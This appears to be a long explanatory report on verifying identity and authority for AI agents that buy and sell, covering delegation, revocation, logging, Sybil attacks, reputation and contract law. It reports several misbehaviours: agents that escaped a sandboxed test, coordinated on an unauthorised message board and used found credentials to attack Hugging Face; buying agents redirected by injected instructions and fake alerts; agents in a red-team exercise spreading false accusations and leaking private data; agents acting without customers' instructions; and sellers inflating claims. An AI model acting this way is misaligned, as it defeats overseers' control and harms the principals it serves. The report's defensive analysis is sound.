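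Permissions also have to narrow because otherwise any agent could evade its limit by giving a sub-agent a wider grant. A purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit, for example, could buy a $35,000 machine by starting a helper with a $35,000 limit and having it place the order. If A₀ is the set of actions the firm allows, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the grants further down the chain, the rule is A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …, meaning each set lies inside the one before.

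This rule is enough for categories of goods, delivery addresses and deadlines, but not for money. Like copies that share a credential, several helpers can overspend together. Three helpers with limits of $15,000 each could spend $45,000, even though each grant is narrower than the purchasing agent's own. The amount an agent has spent plus the budgets it has handed out must not exceed its own budget, so someone has to keep a running total. A payment card works well for this because the issuing bank sees every charge. If the helpers pay different suppliers by invoice, the firm has to keep the total itself, and no supplier can see it.

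OAuth works less well as the chain grows. An extension called token exchange lets an agent swap its token for a new one that identifies both the principal and the agent now acting. The new token can also list the earlier agents, but under the specification the recipient must not use that list in deciding whether to allow a request. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a commentary on the website of Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, when agent A calls agent B and B calls service C, C often receives B's credential but not the limits that the original user set, unless the designers arranged to pass them along.

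NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that carries this context along a chain of calls and helps ensure that permission shrinks at each step. It is meant for services within one trust domain, typically a single company, and the freight company and the courier would be outside that domain.

### The supplier's check

The supplier first needs to recognise the purchasing agent as a legitimate buyer. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the tools websites use to handle automated visitors mainly block them and were not built to confirm that a customer sent the program. A genuine purchasing agent can therefore look like a scraper or a fraudster.

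Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, uses signed web requests to identify an agent's operator. The operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from a program holding that operator's key. If the operator is a large AI company with millions of users, the website's owner still doesn't know which user sent the agent or what that user allowed.

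Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, builds on the same signatures. Visa approves agents, and each signed request shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. The request is tied to one merchant and a short period, so a thief who copies it can't reuse it at another shop. Knowing that Visa has vetted the agent helps merchants guard against impostors, but they need other evidence that the cardholder wanted the particular purchase.

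Agents can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how others can connect to it, and a signature on the card shows whether anyone has altered it. A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. Otsuka and colleagues rated A2A only "partial" because of gaps in how long tokens last, what they cover and how users consent.

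If the supplier offers its price list and order form as software tools, the purchasing agent may instead connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link AI models to outside software. MCP can use OAuth to control access, but identifying the agent is outside its scope by design. Otsuka and colleagues rated both MCP and OAuth "partial". MCP's developers published four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, so the details of an April 2026 assessment may soon be out of date.

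None of this yet shows that the agent may place this order. Eichholtzer rated how well existing public infrastructure can answer the questions that a government service would need to ask before letting an agent act. A supplier has much the same questions:

| What the service needs to establish | World Bank rating | Equivalent in the server sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong | The head of procurement logged in and approved it |
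| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial | The agent acts for the firm |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak | The head of procurement may commit the firm |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" | The grant covers this $18,000 order |

These ratings are one specialist's judgements about government services, not test results. A card network that runs its own checks may do better than the table suggests. Still, the weakest rating is for a check that was already an open problem in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asked then how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Nine months later the World Bank still listed that check as something to build.

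Eichholtzer described three ways for a service to check a grant. It can hold the record itself, as the supplier does when the firm has an account. It can query an authoritative source, as online services do through Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which confirms in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. Or it can accept a signed credential, which she compared to a sealed letter of authority and which the service can check without a connection. Agents dealing with unfamiliar suppliers would benefit most from signed credentials, because the supplier needs only the public key of an issuer it trusts. But a supplier that checks a credential offline can't tell whether the firm has since withdrawn it.

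### Withdrawing permission

*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. Many access tokens are self-contained, so the recipient checks the signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. Suppose the firm notices a problem and withdraws the purchasing agent's permission five minutes after issuing a one-hour token. Suppliers that check only the token will keep accepting it for another 55 minutes. If the agent places a $500 order every minute, each with a different supplier, it will spend $27,500 in that time, which is more than its whole budget, although each supplier sees only one small order.

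If the firm withdraws permission at a random moment in a token's lifetime, the token stays usable for half that lifetime on average. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the average delay from 30 minutes to two and a half. But every agent must then renew its token every five minutes, and if the firm's issuing server goes down, all the firm's agents stop within five minutes. If the supplier instead checks with the firm on every order, there is no delay, but the supplier then depends on the firm's server being up, and a supplier that hasn't dealt with the firm before may not know which server to contact.

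Short lifetimes also help only if the agent can't renew the credential by itself. Thakker warns that an agent often has a refresh token, used to obtain new access tokens, stored beside the short-lived access token. Anyone who steals both effectively has a long-lived credential.

Delegation can lengthen the delay before a withdrawal takes effect. Suppose an agent swaps a one-hour token for a new one-hour token and passes it to a sub-agent, which does the same. If each swap happens at the last moment, the third token expires almost three hours after the firm issued the first, and withdrawing permission during that time has no effect unless someone checks for it at each swap. The firm can prevent this by applying its narrowing rule for spending to expiry times too, so that no sub-agent's grant outlasts the grant it came from. If the firm cancels a grant early, it also has to tell the freight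 company, and the two companies may have no agreed way to do that.

Companies sometimes forget to withdraw an agent's credentials. The main risks listed by the Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity, include identities that remain after a company retires an agent and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities while its permissions stay the same. For example, a firm might give its purchasing agent a tool for editing supplier records without reconsidering the ordering rights it set months before.

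Withdrawal affects only future actions, so it doesn't settle who pays for goods that have already shipped.

### Keeping a log

The firm should be able to show which agent placed an order, on whose instructions and under which grant. Good credentials make much of this possible. If the agent has its own identity and its requests also name the employee who gave it the job, the log records both names. A signed mandate is stronger evidence than a log entry because the firm can't easily edit it after a dispute begins.

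The record may still show that the purchasing agent chose the $18,000 servers but not why it rejected cheaper ones. The firm, the supplier and the freight company also keep separate logs, and the supplier may know the freight agent only by a credential that doesn't mention the firm. If the purchasing agent can write to its own log, someone who takes control of the agent may be able to delete the evidence. It is safer for a separate system to record each action, so that the agent can't edit or prevent the entry.

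### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

A *prompt injection* is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Suppose a dishonest seller offers a server worth $12,000 for $19,500 and hides a sentence in the product description instructing purchasing agents to treat this model as the only one that meets their requirements. A purchasing agent reads the page, drops the cheaper offers and places an order.

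Every check so far succeeds. The process certificate is genuine, and the head of procurement signed the grant. The goods are server hardware, the price is below $20,000, the delivery address is right and the firm hasn't withdrawn anything. The log records an ordinary purchase by an authorised agent, but the firm has overpaid by $7,500.

Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because someone without authority gets a trusted party to use its authority for them. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies warn of it in guidance on agents. TechInformed reports that audit logs may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

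Narrow grants limit the damage. If the seller's hidden text had also called for a $5,000 support package, a fixed program comparing the order with the grant could have rejected the order, because the grant covers only hardware. The firm could also have that program refuse any price more than 10% above what it last paid for similar equipment. These checks work because they are applied by an ordinary program whose rules can't be changed by text on a web page. They can't detect a poor choice among offers that all satisfy the rules.

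Some systems use a separate program, called a proxy, to add the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. Thakker recommends proxies for this purpose but points out that a hijacked agent can still misuse access it legitimately has. If the proxy attaches the credential to whatever the agent sends, it will also sign the $19,500 order.

A person could approve each purchase and might notice the price. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, much as employees have approved attackers' logins after repeated prompts. It mentions an alternative in which the person approves a "flight plan" for the whole task in advance. The head of procurement could approve a single plan to compare at least three named sellers and buy the cheapest suitable model. The agent would need new permission to do anything else, such as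 ordering from a newly found seller.

Agents can misuse valid credentials even when no outside attacker is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working in isolation on a security test. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities, and eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production machines.

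If each credential had been tied to the machine that requested it, the ones they found would probably have been useless to them, but this would not have fixed the vulnerabilities. William Zhang, who works on data and AI at the World Bank, compared running many agents to hosting a party for teenagers. Checking who they are at the door doesn't prevent trouble inside, so the host also has to watch what they do, individually and as a group.

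A valid credential therefore gives the supplier reasonable evidence of who is responsible for an order, which is often what it most needs to know before shipping. The buyer has more to lose from a hijacked agent, because the supplier may be entitled to rely on an order that passed every check. The buyer so has good reason to monitor its agents even if every supplier accepts their credentials.

### NIST's ten design tenets

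*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on NIST's cybersecurity blog on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity. It is part of a NIST project that began with the February concept paper and drew more than 600 responses. The project page calls AI agents "SI agents" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "SI", short for "super intelligence".

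NIST's 10 principles treat each AI agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

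NIST intends organisations to apply the tenets together, in proportion to the risk. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its job requires), separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. In the server sale, these would be a signed grant from the firm, a limit on what the agent can buy, and a program outside the agent that compares each order with the grant. A single company can do all of this internally today.

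NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Judging by the protocols in the server sale, traceability and revocation will be among the hardest to achieve across company boundaries, because a supplier several delegations away may not see the firm's original limits or its decision to withdraw them. Consumers' agents pose an even harder problem. NIST notes that a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from its user if the user has shared a password.

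More of the people who responded to NIST favour adapting existing standards than replacing them, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has also chosen to adapt them. It plans to test the tenets in demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology.

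## Fraud by impersonation and false identities

A criminal can use agents to commit fraud in a server sale in three ways. In *impersonation*, the criminal poses as an agent that the other side already trusts, for example by logging in to the supplier's ordering system as the firm's purchasing agent. In *hijacking*, the criminal turns the real agent against its principal, as the dishonest seller did with hidden text about a $19,500 server. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many separate participants, such as fifty suppliers that praise one another.

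Signed credentials work well against impersonation but do little against hijacking. Their value against a Sybil attack depends on how hard they are to get. A person who can obtain fifty valid credentials can mislead a buyer as well as someone with fifty forged ones.

### Unvetted agents in bank accounts

Impersonation is easiest where an agent has no identity of its own. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that in October 2026 major US banks were finding AI agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, but some agents appeared to act without the customer's instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. The article relies mostly on unnamed sources.

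An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Suppose a bank receives three requests to move $5,000 to an account elsewhere, one from the customer, one from an agent the customer told to find a better savings rate, and one from a thief's agent using a stolen password. If all three logins pass the same checks, the bank cannot tell from the logins which request to refuse.

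Giving each agent a separate token with its own limit would stop some unwanted transfers, and budgeting apps already get read-only access to balances in a similar way. But the bank still couldn't tell whether an agent acting within its limit was doing what the customer had asked.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied that most of the activity appeared to come from customers who had shared their logins so that agents could act for them. This might break the banks' terms, he wrote, but these were "in no way cyberattacks", according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. He still called full access with a customer's password a separate category of risk. Mills largely agreed on the facts, telling CBS that the agents had not hacked or drained accounts. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent phoned a bank to complain without first asking the account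 holder.

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and CBS News reported a broader denial that covered any unauthorised agent activity. Mills's sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents, which it could have done as a precaution. The denials are weak evidence that no such agents were present, because a bank that can't tell agents from customers might not notice them.

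A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' logins, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. This fits with Mills's account if banks can often recognise that a program is at work but not who sent it. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported a confirmed loss to a customer. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. That number is small, but it includes only the attempts that Schwab recognises. These reports are good evidence that banks have an identification problem, but weak evidence that criminals are already exploiting it on a large scale.

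JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup also refuse to let outside agents log in as customers, while Wells Fargo changed its terms so that customers use agents at their own risk. Banks have both security and commercial reasons to keep agents out. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could automatically move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to others paying 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

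Several banks, unable to tell fraudulent agents from legitimate ones, blocked them all. Whatever the banks' motives, a supplier might react in much the same way after hearing about bogus orders from one brand of purchasing agent. Blocking every agent limits fraud but also shuts out honest users.

### Why bot filters block honest agents

Fraud filters compare each payment with normal human behaviour and flag anything unusual. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of human browsing. This looks like an automated attack, but legitimate agents also shop this way. Brodsky calls this a paradox, because tools that protect payments from bots may now hold back purchases by agents (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

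Better bot detection doesn't separate customers' agents from thieves' programs. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 automated logins in a month, 9,900 from customers' agents and 100 from thieves' programs. A filter that recognises 95% of automated logins would block 9,405 of the customers' logins and 95 of the thieves', so 99% of the logins it blocked would be legitimate. Making the filter less strict would let through more of both groups in the same proportion, because it measures how human a login looks, not whether the customer approved it.

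Banks can also look at what a login is used for, such as paying a new recipient. But an agent that moves a customer's savings to a better account may transfer most of the balance to an unfamiliar bank in the middle of the night, just as a thief would.

Blocking also gives honest agents a reason to hide that they are agents. Amazon has put technical blocks on Meta's assistant Muse, and Delta and Yelp have shut agents out too. A developer whose agent identifies itself may lose access that a rival keeps by making its agent click and type like a person. John Fiske, who chairs a digital identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, counts agents posing as human users among the biggest risks, according to Biometric Update. As more honest agents imitate people, imitation becomes a less useful sign of fraud for filters.

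A signal that only an approved agent can send would remove much of agents' reason to hide. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Such a signal would help only if thieves couldn't copy it, so it would need something like the signed requests in Visa's protocol. Visa and the payments companies BILL and Billtrust have begun a live pilot in which Billtrust recognises a paying agent through that protocol before BILL completes the invoice payment.

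In another pilot, an agent for the South Korean card issuer Hyundai Card managed euros in an account at J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys. A Kinexys agent checked each currency request against a signed mandate, then carried it out, refused it or passed it to a person. Both pilots involve companies that had already agreed to work together. Daly writes that the pilots are far from letting agents choose vendors and negotiate on their own.

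### Turning a buying agent against its principal

A fraudster who can't impersonate a trusted agent may still be able to mislead it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. A purchase that missed any of them was worth nothing, so a buying agent had to question the businesses as well as compare prices.

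For the manipulation test, businesses put one of five tactics in their descriptions:

- invented awards and certifications;
- invented reviews and customer numbers;
- false warnings about rival businesses;
- text imitating a system instruction to always choose this business;
- text imitating an emergency alert, with claims that rivals were under investigation.

Honest descriptions served as the control.

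Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one of three possible payments to a manipulative business, but Gemini averaged 1.6 when the fake emergency alert appeared in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. The two smaller models were also especially easy to sway with fake awards and reviews.

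Shared standards would help with some of these tactics. If the organisation behind an award signed a digital certificate for each winner, a buying agent could reject any claim without a valid signature, but certificates would not stop the hidden instructions.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. They estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A fraudulent seller could exploit this without any deception, just by answering faster than honest sellers.

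These models are now old, but newer ones still bargain badly. In Microsoft's follow-up test, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, buying agents running on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated with a selling agent over one product. If a buyer would pay up to $200 and a seller would accept as little as $100, a deal at $100 scores 1 for the buyer's agent and a deal at $200 scores 0. The buying agents closed nearly every deal but scored close to 0. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for the user's interests raised its score by only 0.12.

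Buying agents scored about as badly with sellers that tried to manipulate them as with ordinary sellers, probably because the ordinary sellers had already taken nearly everything. A bad deal is therefore not necessarily fraud, since an agent can lose most of its principal's money buying from a fully identified seller that uses no tricks.

Selling agents can also be victims. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, generated about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles. A buyer might claim that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" capped the price of beans, or that its payment system could not mathematically go any higher. The beans were worth $4 each to the seller, so any lower price was a loss. In 1,000 negotiations between two GPT-5 agents without these tactics, neither side took a loss. Against buyers that used the tactics, the seller took a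 loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5 and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

A 0.5% failure rate matters more if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, 139 attempts give a more than 50% chance of at least one success. A seller that recognised the buyer could stop negotiating after the third suspicious story, but a buyer that used a new name each time would always look like a first-time customer.

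Agents also exaggerate without any instruction to deceive. In *Toolflation* (2026), selling agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and buying agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, but the descriptions eventually claimed more data fields than the vendors' originals. Identifying the sellers wouldn't prevent this exaggeration, though it would help buyers remember who had exaggerated.

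### One party with many names

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants in a network. His paper covered computer networks with no central operator, which relied on several participants to store a file or check a result, assuming most would be honest. This protection fails if one attacker controls most of the identities.

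Douceur considered whether participants could detect false names without an authority to certify them. They could give every name a puzzle that keeps a computer busy and require all the answers at the same time, since one computer can't do the work of many at once. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the slowest computer. If that computer is a cheap phone, an attacker with a server 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 participants.

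Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't work either. If three recommendations are enough to get in, an attacker with three accepted names can admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without some central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Agents make false identities easier to maintain. A person with fifty accounts used to have to write plausible messages for each one, and a language model now does this for very little money. Registering an identity can also cost almost nothing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, according to the security firm Wiz, which found the site's database exposed in early 2026.

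That is about 88 agents per owner on average, but the site didn't limit registrations, so most owners may have had one agent each while a few registered hundreds of thousands. The count doesn't show how many agents were active, or how many were really AI, since people could post as agents. It isn't evidence of fraud either, because owning many agents is legitimate and Moltbook is a place for posting, not a marketplace. It does show that the number of names on an open network is a very poor guide to the number of people behind them.

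*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated the effect of false names on a used-car market. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all AI agents, traded over 50 rounds. One dishonest party controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones, varying the writing style so that the listings looked unrelated. When bad reviews pushed a seller's score below 0.3, the dishonest party replaced that seller with a new name that started at 0.8.

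In the twelve-seller car market studied by Karten and colleagues, a dishonest party using three false names took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine false names, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers still avoided most of the bad cars, but purchases fell from about ten per round with three false names to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers passing on suspicious listings. Some of the fall may also have come from having fewer honest sellers, since each false name replaced one, leaving only three when there were nine false names.

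The simulation suggests that fraud can shrink a market even when the fraudsters sell little, because buyers turn down honest sellers too. It had only 24 participants and three runs of each setting, so the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for other markets.

### What a free name costs everyone else

Reputation is supposed to replace formal identity checks, since buyers can avoid a seller with bad reviews even if they don't know who it is. In the 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained that when sellers can easily change names, one with bad reviews can come back as a newcomer. If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, a bad reputation does the seller no harm.

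Friedman and Resnick showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a record. In their model, when there are many players who sometimes make mistakes and can change names freely, no other arrangement does much better. In Karten and colleagues' market, by contrast, a new name started at 0.8 while the fraudster's used names had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.5, so the fraudster gained immediately by changing names.

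A marketplace can also deter cheating by charging an entry cost. Suppose a seller who takes payment and ships nothing gains $500, and the marketplace catches half of all such cheats, too late to recover the money. If new identities are free, the marketplace can only close the account, so cheating earns $500 every time. Suppose instead that each new seller must pay a deposit D and loses it if caught. A cheat then loses D/2 on average, so cheating stops being profitable when D reaches $1,000. In general, if G is the gain and q is the chance of being caught, the deposit must be at least G/q. A marketplace that catches only one cheat in ten would need a deposit of $5,000.

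Honest newcomers have to pay the $1,000 too. A small seller who earns $20 per sale has to put up as much as 50 sales would earn before making the first one. If the seller borrows the money at 10% interest, the deposit costs $100 a year even if the marketplace eventually returns it. Some honest sellers will decide joining isn't worth it. Friedman and Resnick noted this drawback of entry fees, which make newcomers trustworthy but keep some out.

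A fixed deposit also fails to deter a seller who can cheat many buyers at once. An agent could accept twenty orders in a minute, ship none of them and gain $10,000 while risking the same $1,000. The deposit would have to grow with the value of a seller's open orders, which would burden honest, fast-growing sellers most.

Cheating is less profitable if all of a principal's names can be traced back to it and cheating under any of them closes them all. Suppose a company expects to earn $300 a month from the marketplace over the next five years, or $18,000 in total. Cheating once would gain it $500 but carry a 50% chance of losing the $18,000. The expected loss is $9,000, so the company has a strong reason to stay honest even without paying a deposit. Any seller with more than $1,000 of future profit at stake would also lose money on average by cheating, and an honest newcomer who plans to stay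 pays nothing up front.

This protection is weaker against a principal with little future to lose, such as a company near bankruptcy or a criminal who plans to disappear after one large sale. A single $50,000 fraud would still tempt the company with $18,000 at stake. The protection also depends on other buyers hearing about the fraud. In an open environment, Reid and colleagues' cheating agent could keep its name and move to a marketplace with no access to the record.

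### Capturing a reputation system

Reputation can also mislead when no agent changes its name. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. Agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

In one test, an attacker got an agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. Because the attacker never posted in public, nothing in the activity led back to them.

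Requiring one name per person wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents that repeated the false claim were not the attacker's accounts. Good records of who messaged whom might have revealed the attacker afterwards. But the claim spread because the agents treated repetition as evidence.

In another test, an attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims complied. One received three messages within eight seconds and sent a summary of its private conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its standing instructions. These agents had tried to check the story, but the attacker controlled everyone they asked, much as Douceur's attacker controls the members who vouch for newcomers. Some agents refused, and one replied that several agents making the same claim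 did not amount to a credential.

A credential would have helped here, because the auditors' messages would have lacked a signature from the victims' own company. Agents could also ignore confirmation from anyone suggested by the person making the claim. Microsoft Research recommends checking that sources are independent and limiting how fast messages spread.

Fraudsters can also build a good reputation honestly and then use it to defraud people. The adversarial agents in *BazaarBench* (2026), a test marketplace for trading between consumers, keep their existing ratings and are instructed to exploit them. They can list goods they don't own or sell one item to several buyers. Requiring deposits from new accounts offers little protection against an old account with excellent reviews.

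### One credential per person

Douceur's result and the deposit example both suggest the need for an authority that gives each person one root credential and links all their agents' credentials to it. One person could still run 1,000 agents, but a marketplace would know they had the same owner and could give them one shared reputation and one shared limit. Friedman and Resnick proposed something similar, a free name that its holder can't replace, and described how to issue one using standard encryption.

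Someone has to check that each person gets only one root credential. If a marketplace accepts ten issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to collect ten. One person can also own several companies, so a company-level credential such as the Legal Entity Identifier wouldn't reveal a common owner without reliable ownership records.

People can also sell or rent out their credentials. In the marketplace with $500 frauds, a criminal who can rent a stranger's root credential for $100 pays far less than the $1,000 needed to deter cheating. The rental price would rise if the stranger lost something valuable after a fraud, such as access to all marketplaces. But a punishment that harsh would also hurt victims of credential theft.

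Privacy also limits the scheme. If every marketplace sees the same root, they can combine their records of what a person's agents buy. Giving each marketplace a different name derived from the root prevents this, but a cheat banned from one marketplace can then join another with a clean record. To pass on the ban without revealing the person's other activity, the marketplaces would need a shared system for reporting fraud and correcting false reports.

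### Detecting clusters of false names

Without root credentials, marketplaces have to infer which names belong to the same party, for example by looking for accounts that share a payment method, were registered within the same minute, or review only one another. Buyers can also check listings for warning signs. Karten and colleagues told a buying agent to compare each price with the claimed quality and check whether the seller's reputation matched the description. When the fraudster used six false names, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%.

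A small model trained to spot the false sellers detected 92% of them, up from 88% before training, even as the number of false names rose from three to about seven. It still bought from the fraudster at a rate of 11%. It was also cautious with honest sellers, buying their cars at a rate of only 17% to 33%. It trained against a fixed copy of a model, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against a fraudster who studied its decisions and adapted.

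Clusters of false identities are harder to detect because many honest agents also run on the same few models, write in similar styles and connect from the same cloud providers. Ten thousand customers using one popular shopping assistant could look like one fraudster with 10,000 names. A marketplace operator can check the bank accounts and delivery addresses behind the names. In an open environment, an individual supplier may see only two or three of the fraudster's names, too few to reveal a pattern.

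## Agreements that exceed an agent's authority

An agent can commit its principal to a deal the principal has not authorised, even when nobody involved is dishonest. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for server hardware over several days. The firm sets a limit of $20,000, then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its permission system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the price is $18,000, the firm has committed $8,000 more than it meant to allow, and the order would have looked normal to the supplier.

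Whether a firm has to pay under an agreement its agent made depends on the rules for when an agent's promise binds its principal. Courts settled these rules long ago for human agents but have settled only a few for software.

### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, an agent has *actual authority* to do whatever the principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. An agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's own words or conduct lead a counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent may act. For example, if a firm's head of procurement makes an ordinary purchase that exceeds a spending cap set in a private memo, the firm is usually still bound by it, because the supplier knew the person's title but not about the memo.

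Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so a buyer can't gain the power to sign for $35,000 just by telling a supplier they have it. The same should apply to an AI agent, which can state a wrong limit as confidently as a right one. A supplier would have a weak case if it relied only on the agent's word, but a strong one if it relied on a grant signed by the firm.

A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorised deal, meaning adopt it afterwards, for example by keeping the goods once it knows the facts. If it doesn't, the counterparty can often claim compensation from a human agent who overstated their authority.

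### Why the law treats software as a tool

In most legal systems, software cannot be an agent in this sense. Agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act and owes duties to the principal, and a program can neither consent nor owe duties. The UK law firm Cripps therefore calls an AI system an instrument through which its user acts. Its *Artificial acceptance* concludes that users are bound by the terms their systems accept, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them.

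Some lawyers apply agency law to chatbots by analogy. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares a customer's reasonable belief in a chatbot to apparent authority. The more a company presents the chatbot as an official channel, the more likely the chatbot's statements are to bind the company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same idea to a British shop whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

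The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the supplier has seen nothing from the firm about what its purchasing agent may do. By analogy with agency law, the supplier might lose, because the firm did nothing to suggest that the agent could place the order. If the agent is treated as a tool, the order is the firm's own act, and the firm needs some other ground for avoiding it. But if the supplier can see a $20,000 limit and accepts a $35,000 order anyway, it will struggle to enforce the order under either approach. A standard grant of authority that suppliers could read would therefore remove much of the uncertainty, whichever approach the courts choose.

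### What the statutes settle

In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) covers contracts made by "electronic agents", programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms.

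A firm therefore can't escape a contract merely because no person saw it. But the Act leaves the contract's terms to other law, and it has no special rule for a company whose own program makes a bad deal. The drafters' comments call such a program a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters also foresaw programs that might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt.

The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) protects contracts formed by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In a dispute over authority, the parties often disagree about whether it is.

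The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under the default rule, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The parties can agree on another procedure. According to the commission's official guide, the rule only identifies the person behind the action and leaves the legal consequences to other law. The rule also leaves agency law in place.

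Countries may add an optional article on surprises. Under it, the counterparty can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the counterparty knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

If a ten-person firm's agent ordered 10,000 servers by mistake, the firm could probably use this article, because the supplier ought to have noticed. The firm could not use it if the output surprised both sides and neither had reason to suspect a mistake. In that case, UNCITRAL's starting point is that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

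### Air Canada's chatbot and a 250-fold price

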